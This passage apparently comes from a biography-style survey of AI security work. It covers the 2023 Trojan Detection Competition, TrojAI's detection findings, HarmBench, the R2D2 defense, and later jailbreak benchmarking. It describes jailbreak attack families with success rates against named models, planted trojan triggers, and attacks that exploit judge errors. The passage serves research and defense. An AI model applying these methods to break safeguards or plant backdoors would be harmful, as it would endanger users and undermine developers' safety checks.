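For each target *i*, *Pᵢ* is the set of planted triggers and *Sᵢ* is the set of submitted triggers. Recall is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the submitted trigger most like it. A high recall means that the entrant submitted triggers close to those the organizers planted. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) is computed without the planted triggers, by comparing the target text *T* with the text *O* that the model produces for each of the *n* submitted triggers. A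 high REASR means that the submitted triggers work, even if they are not the planted ones.

The winning entry for the smaller model scored 0.987 on REASR and 0.167 on recall. Its recall was no better than chance. Maloyan and colleagues report that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers. Recovering exactly two of every ten triggers, with nothing else even partly right, would have scored 0.2. The three baseline methods did badly on both measures, with recall of 0.105 to 0.131 and REASR of 0.030 to 0.056.

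Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) wrote in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, "Nobody found the intended trojans". They had won the contest for the smaller model and come second in the other. They and the other leading teams had found different inputs with the same effect. The official ranking averaged the two scores, so it mainly rewarded skill at forcing a model to produce a given text.

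Maloyan and colleagues' own tests help to explain the failure. They started a search at each planted trigger and let it move to nearby texts that made the target more likely. In the smaller model, the search stayed at only about 33% of the planted triggers. In an earlier practice version, before the organizers made the trojans harder to find, the figure was 5.5%. For most triggers, some nearby text made the target more likely than the planted trigger did, so a search guided by that likelihood moves away from the right answer. They tried several other goals for the search, but none singled out the planted triggers.

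If a good enough search can force a model to produce almost any text, finding an input that produces a harmful command doesn't prove that anyone planted a trojan. The model might just be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, as most are.

Straznickas and colleagues expected the problem to be harder outside a competition, where the defender wouldn't know the target texts or have any sample triggers, and might not have the original model. They also thought telling whether a model contains a trojan is probably much easier than recovering its trigger. The 2023 challenge didn't test this, so it doesn't overturn the detection results of 2022. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the gap between REASR and recall widens as models grow, but nobody has checked this on larger models.

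### The red-teaming track

The red-teaming track used two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. For each model, entrants had to build an automated method that could produce 50 different inputs to elicit each of 50 undesirable behaviors, such as writing a bomb threat. The computing limit for the smaller model allowed about 69 seconds per input.

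Each entry had 2,500 replies to judge, so the scoring was partly automated. According to CodaLab, classifiers scored the replies first, and people then judged the results of the ten highest-scoring teams. The human scores decided the final order, as Mazeika (2023) confirmed in *TDC 2023 Update*.

Straznickas and colleagues, who came fourth with the smaller model, were surprised by how often it promised to help, or even began the task, and then refused mid-sentence. Many attacks at the time aimed only to make a model begin its reply by agreeing, so counting such openings as successes would have overstated how well the attacks worked. The team also complained that researchers often tested new attacks on models that were easy to break, or compared them with poorly tuned versions of older attacks. HarmBench, the benchmark that Forsyth and several of the other organizers released in 2024, drew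 on data from this track.

### Trojan detection in 2025 and 2026

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) later tried to distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. Their method first narrows down the words that might belong to a trigger, then searches for candidates, and finally checks each candidate. The check uses reworded prompts with the same meaning and specially designed changes to the text to separate real triggers from other strings with a similar effect. They considered this check critical and described their results as promising.

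The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a trojan in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, as the Exness team did in 2022. It is fast, but it works best when the defender has a reference set of other models, and it gets much worse as models grow. The two main limits of the 2022 results were therefore serious. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, takes far more computing power but was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially on larger models.

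Both approaches had trouble with clean models. A network can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and this "natural" trojan can set off a detector even though nobody planted it. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they had trained on, and small changes in how the next batch of models was trained could make them less accurate. Combining detectors from several teams helped on the test data, but less consistently on data the program had held back.

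Trojans remain easier to detect in image networks. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) introduces a detector called MIST and tests it against eight attacks, with ten clean and ten trojaned networks for each. MIST classified all 20 networks correctly for seven of the attacks and 85% of them for the other. Neural Cleanse, one of the 2022 baselines, classified between 50% and 85% correctly. But unlike the older detectors, MIST needs a trusted clean copy of the network from before its latest round of training.

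Reese and colleagues describe trojans in large language models as "an unsolved security challenge". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers had some success detecting trojan behavior with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes often worked best in the early and middle layers, but their accuracy depended on how the attacker had trained the trojan into the model. Probes also normally need labeled examples, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have none.

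A defender who detects a trojan still has a damaged model. Reese and colleagues found ways to weaken a trojan, but none that was guaranteed to remove it without harming the model's normal performance. Their program also left out reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the systems that people now use most.

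## HarmBench and the years since, 2024 to 2026

Entrants in the 2023 red-teaming track all attacked the same models under the same rules, but researchers outside the competition had no common test. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. One counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, another used GPT-4 to judge replies to 50 requests, and a third had people judge replies to 40. The papers also rarely tested the same attacks, so nobody could say which worked best.

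Red-teaming language models differs from the problem Forsyth worked on in 2017. An adversarial perturbation has to preserve the meaning of an input, whereas a red-teaming attacker can write anything that gets a harmful reply. Defenders therefore try to restrict what the model outputs, instead of making it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

### How HarmBench works

The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that produce the behavior the attacker wanted:

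$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),\, y\right)$$

Here *y* is the harmful behavior, *g* the attack method, *f* the target model and *xᵢ* one of the *N* inputs the attack generates. The model's reply, *f_T(xᵢ)*, stops after *T* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The judge *c* gives 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if not. The model always picks its most likely next token, so the same input gets the same reply.

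With the older phrase-matching judges, changing the output length *T* alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different lengths. Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 tokens.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors: 400 use only text and 110 include an image. The text behaviors consist of 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 "contextual" requests, which come with a document the model has to use. They cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. To choose them, the team summarized the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote behaviors that would break laws or widely held norms, and removed those that many people might want for legitimate reasons. Researchers may tune their methods on the 100 validation behaviors but not on the 410 test behaviors.

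In a HarmBench evaluation, the attack method generates inputs for each behavior, the target model replies, and a judge labels each reply. For copyright requests, a program checks the reply for passages from the original work. For everything else, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained for the task. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wanted, even if the code it writes doesn't run, which separates the model's compliance from its ability.

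The team also tested judges on three kinds of unusual reply: those that open with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful replies to some other request. The HarmBench judge was right 95.7%, 98.0% and 93.4% of the time, while phrase matching was right 45.2%, 28.2% and 35.2% of the time. On a separate set of replies, the HarmBench judge matched human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 judge. Some attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, which lets them exploit its mistakes. HarmBench therefore supplies a second judge for these attacks and forbids optimizing against the first.

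### The 2024 comparison

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. The table gives the success rates of six kinds of attack on the 400 text behaviors. R2D2, in the last column, is the team's own defense.

| Kind of attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna 7B | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided suffix search | 32.5% | 65.5% | 69.5% | 5.5% |
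| Genetic search | 0.5% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 9.3% | 53.5% | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Tree search by an attacker model | 9.3% | 51.0% | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| Persuasion | 2.7% | 18.9% | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Fixed human-written templates | 0.8% | 39.0% | 66.0% | 13.6% |

No attack worked on every model. Genetic search was the strongest of the six against Zephyr and the weakest against Llama 2. The team also concluded that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but this is less certain for closed models. No attack succeeded more than 4.1% of the time against Claude 2.1, though the team had no access to its weights, which some attacks need, and could not switch off Anthropic's filters.

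Robustness did not depend on size either, contrary to earlier findings. Suffix search succeeded 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of the time against the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Training made a much bigger difference. Vicuna 7B is a version of Llama 2 7B that other developers trained on chatbot conversations, and the same attack worked on it twice as often as on Meta's own chat version. The team compared only a few sizes in each family, none above 72 billion parameters, so the finding may not extend to much larger models. Size did matter for copyright, probably because small models can't reproduce the texts. When asked directly, the three sizes of Qwen, from smallest to largest, reproduced protected text for 4%, 10% and 26% of requests.

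### The R2D2 defense

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, in this case attacks found by suffix search. Generating one attack takes about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, and R2D2 uses eight attacks at each of 500 training steps. Building them all from scratch would take over 1,300 hours on one processor. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attacks, improved eight of them slightly at each step, and reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

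After each update to the attacks, training adjusts the model to reduce two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

In these formulas, *f_θ(t | x)* is the probability that the model replies to input *x* with text *t*, and *tᵢ* is the compliant opening that the attack is meant to produce. The first loss is 2.3 if the model gives that opening a probability of 90%, and 0.1 if the probability is 10%. The second loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, from ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful.

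R2D2 cut the success rate of suffix search from 69.5% to 5.5%, the lowest of any model the team tested with that attack. It also helped against genetic search and fixed templates, but much less against attacks in which another model rewrites the request, such as tree search, which still succeeded 60.8% of the time. The team suggested training against several kinds of attack.

As with SafetyNet, attacks without access to the model's internals did better than the one that used its gradients, which can be a sign that a defense is hiding its gradients. This is only suggestive here, because the attacks also search for different kinds of text. Nobody had designed any of the 18 attacks to beat R2D2, so the comparison could not show how R2D2 would do against an adaptive attack. In that respect, it was a weaker test than the one SafetyNet faced in 2017.

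It is also uncertain how much R2D2's training reduced the model's ordinary ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat model built on the same base and 7.34 for Zephyr 7B. Zephyr had an extra stage of training, so R2D2's method can't account for all of the larger gap. HarmBench would not reveal an overly cautious model, because it contains only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

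### Criticisms and replies

Much of the later criticism concerns automatic judges. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench behaviors, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. The HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45% for one model on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy on all replies would be higher, because the labelers saw only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. But success rates are calculated from flagged replies, and people considered 78% of the ones they labeled harmless. An attack that generates thousands of replies and keeps the one with the highest score can therefore appear successful mainly because it finds replies that the judge wrongly flags.

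Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where *α* is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose that two models both have a true rate of 50%, and that the judge is 80% accurate on each. If it catches 90% of harmful replies from one model and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%.

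The best defense of HarmBench is that the older method, phrase matching, was worse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching, but 2.7% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. In one set of 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English. HarmBench's judge checks for the behavior itself, so it should reject such replies, provided that researchers use it as intended and give it the original behavior. *SoK* (2025) reports that when the judge received the disguised request instead of the original one, its verdicts on one attack's saved replies changed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

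Testing one predictable reply per input makes results easier to reproduce, but real chatbots vary their answers. In the 2024 comparison, Llama 2 7B complied with 0.8% of direct requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent it 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, and for half of the requests, their language-model judge rated at least one reply harmful. Some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic, and one wrong rating among 100 replies is enough to count a request, so the true figure may be lower.

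The fixed, public set of behaviors is another weakness. Developers could train on the test behaviors, and HarmBench has only a rule against it. The team designed the framework so that others could add behaviors, but additions would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

It is also doubtful how much real harm the benchmark measures. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this objection. One of them spent up to ten minutes per request looking for answers on Google, and found them for 50% and 55% of requests from two earlier datasets but for none of 20 contextual requests from HarmBench. When asked directly, models also complied with 46.2% of contextual requests on average, compared with 23.9% of standard requests. But the search test was small and left out HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which the team had modeled on older datasets, including one of the two in the test.

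Counting attempts as successes widens the gap between the score and real harm. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), some HarmBench labels reflect whether an attack worked rather than whether the reply would help someone cause harm. A defense in *Fool's Gold* (2026) uses that difference by training open models to give convincing but wrong answers to anyone who strips out their safety training. On HarmBench's standard requests and another benchmark, the defended models' answers contained fatal flaws 1.3 to 44 times as often as undefended models' answers of similar apparent quality. HarmBench's rules would presumably still count many of these useless answers as successful attacks.

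### Red teaming in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HarmBench widely, though often only parts of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists it among five benchmarks that recur in red-teaming research. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends HarmBench's 400 text requests directly to models, without the original attacks or judge. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, which draws on results for 81 models, classes the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

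That applies to direct requests, but models still differ widely when attacked. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Claude models almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without an attack. Some other models that had seemed safe did much worse when attacked.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives more recent figures for three Anthropic models. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and steered the search for attacks with a scoring guide like HarmBench's, but counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five other models agreed that it had succeeded.

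| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search by an attacker model | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The newest model did worst, though Franco used a different attacker model against it, which may explain part of the gap. These rates are not comparable with those of 2024, because the requests, judges and attack settings all differ. Defenses have generally worked much better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones.

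AI companies now publish results for repeated attempts as well. VentureBeat reported that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower reported rates suggest that the model consistently resisted some attacks, which can't be inferred from a single-attempt rate.

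Another approach is to measure what an attack costs. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI ranked four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its testers estimated the cost of finding a method that would reliably make each model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

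HarmBench has not ended the confusion that prompted it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that benchmarks still differ in their requests, attacks, judges and scoring rules, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

### Forsyth's own remarks

In his most recent published comments on the failings of AI, in October 2025, Forsyth told Wranovics that image generators can be "fantastically stupid" about simple geometry. He said his newer research suggested that the fault was "kind of profoundly woven into the fabric of the generator", and added, "We don't know how or why." He said of computer vision as a whole that "the reserves of ignorance are huge". He was also using generators to extract information about the images they make and to change the lighting in them.

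He did not discuss AI risk or regulation in that interview. There is no known personal statement from him on either subject, and no known open letter with his signature, though either could exist. The nearest thing is a worksheet on existential risk at the end of the HarmBench paper. It describes a future in which terrorists use AI to help make biological weapons, and suggests that better red teaming could reduce that danger and perhaps the risk from "rogue AIs". The worksheet follows a template by Hendrycks and Mazeika and was written on behalf of all twelve authors, so it is weak evidence of Forsyth's own views.
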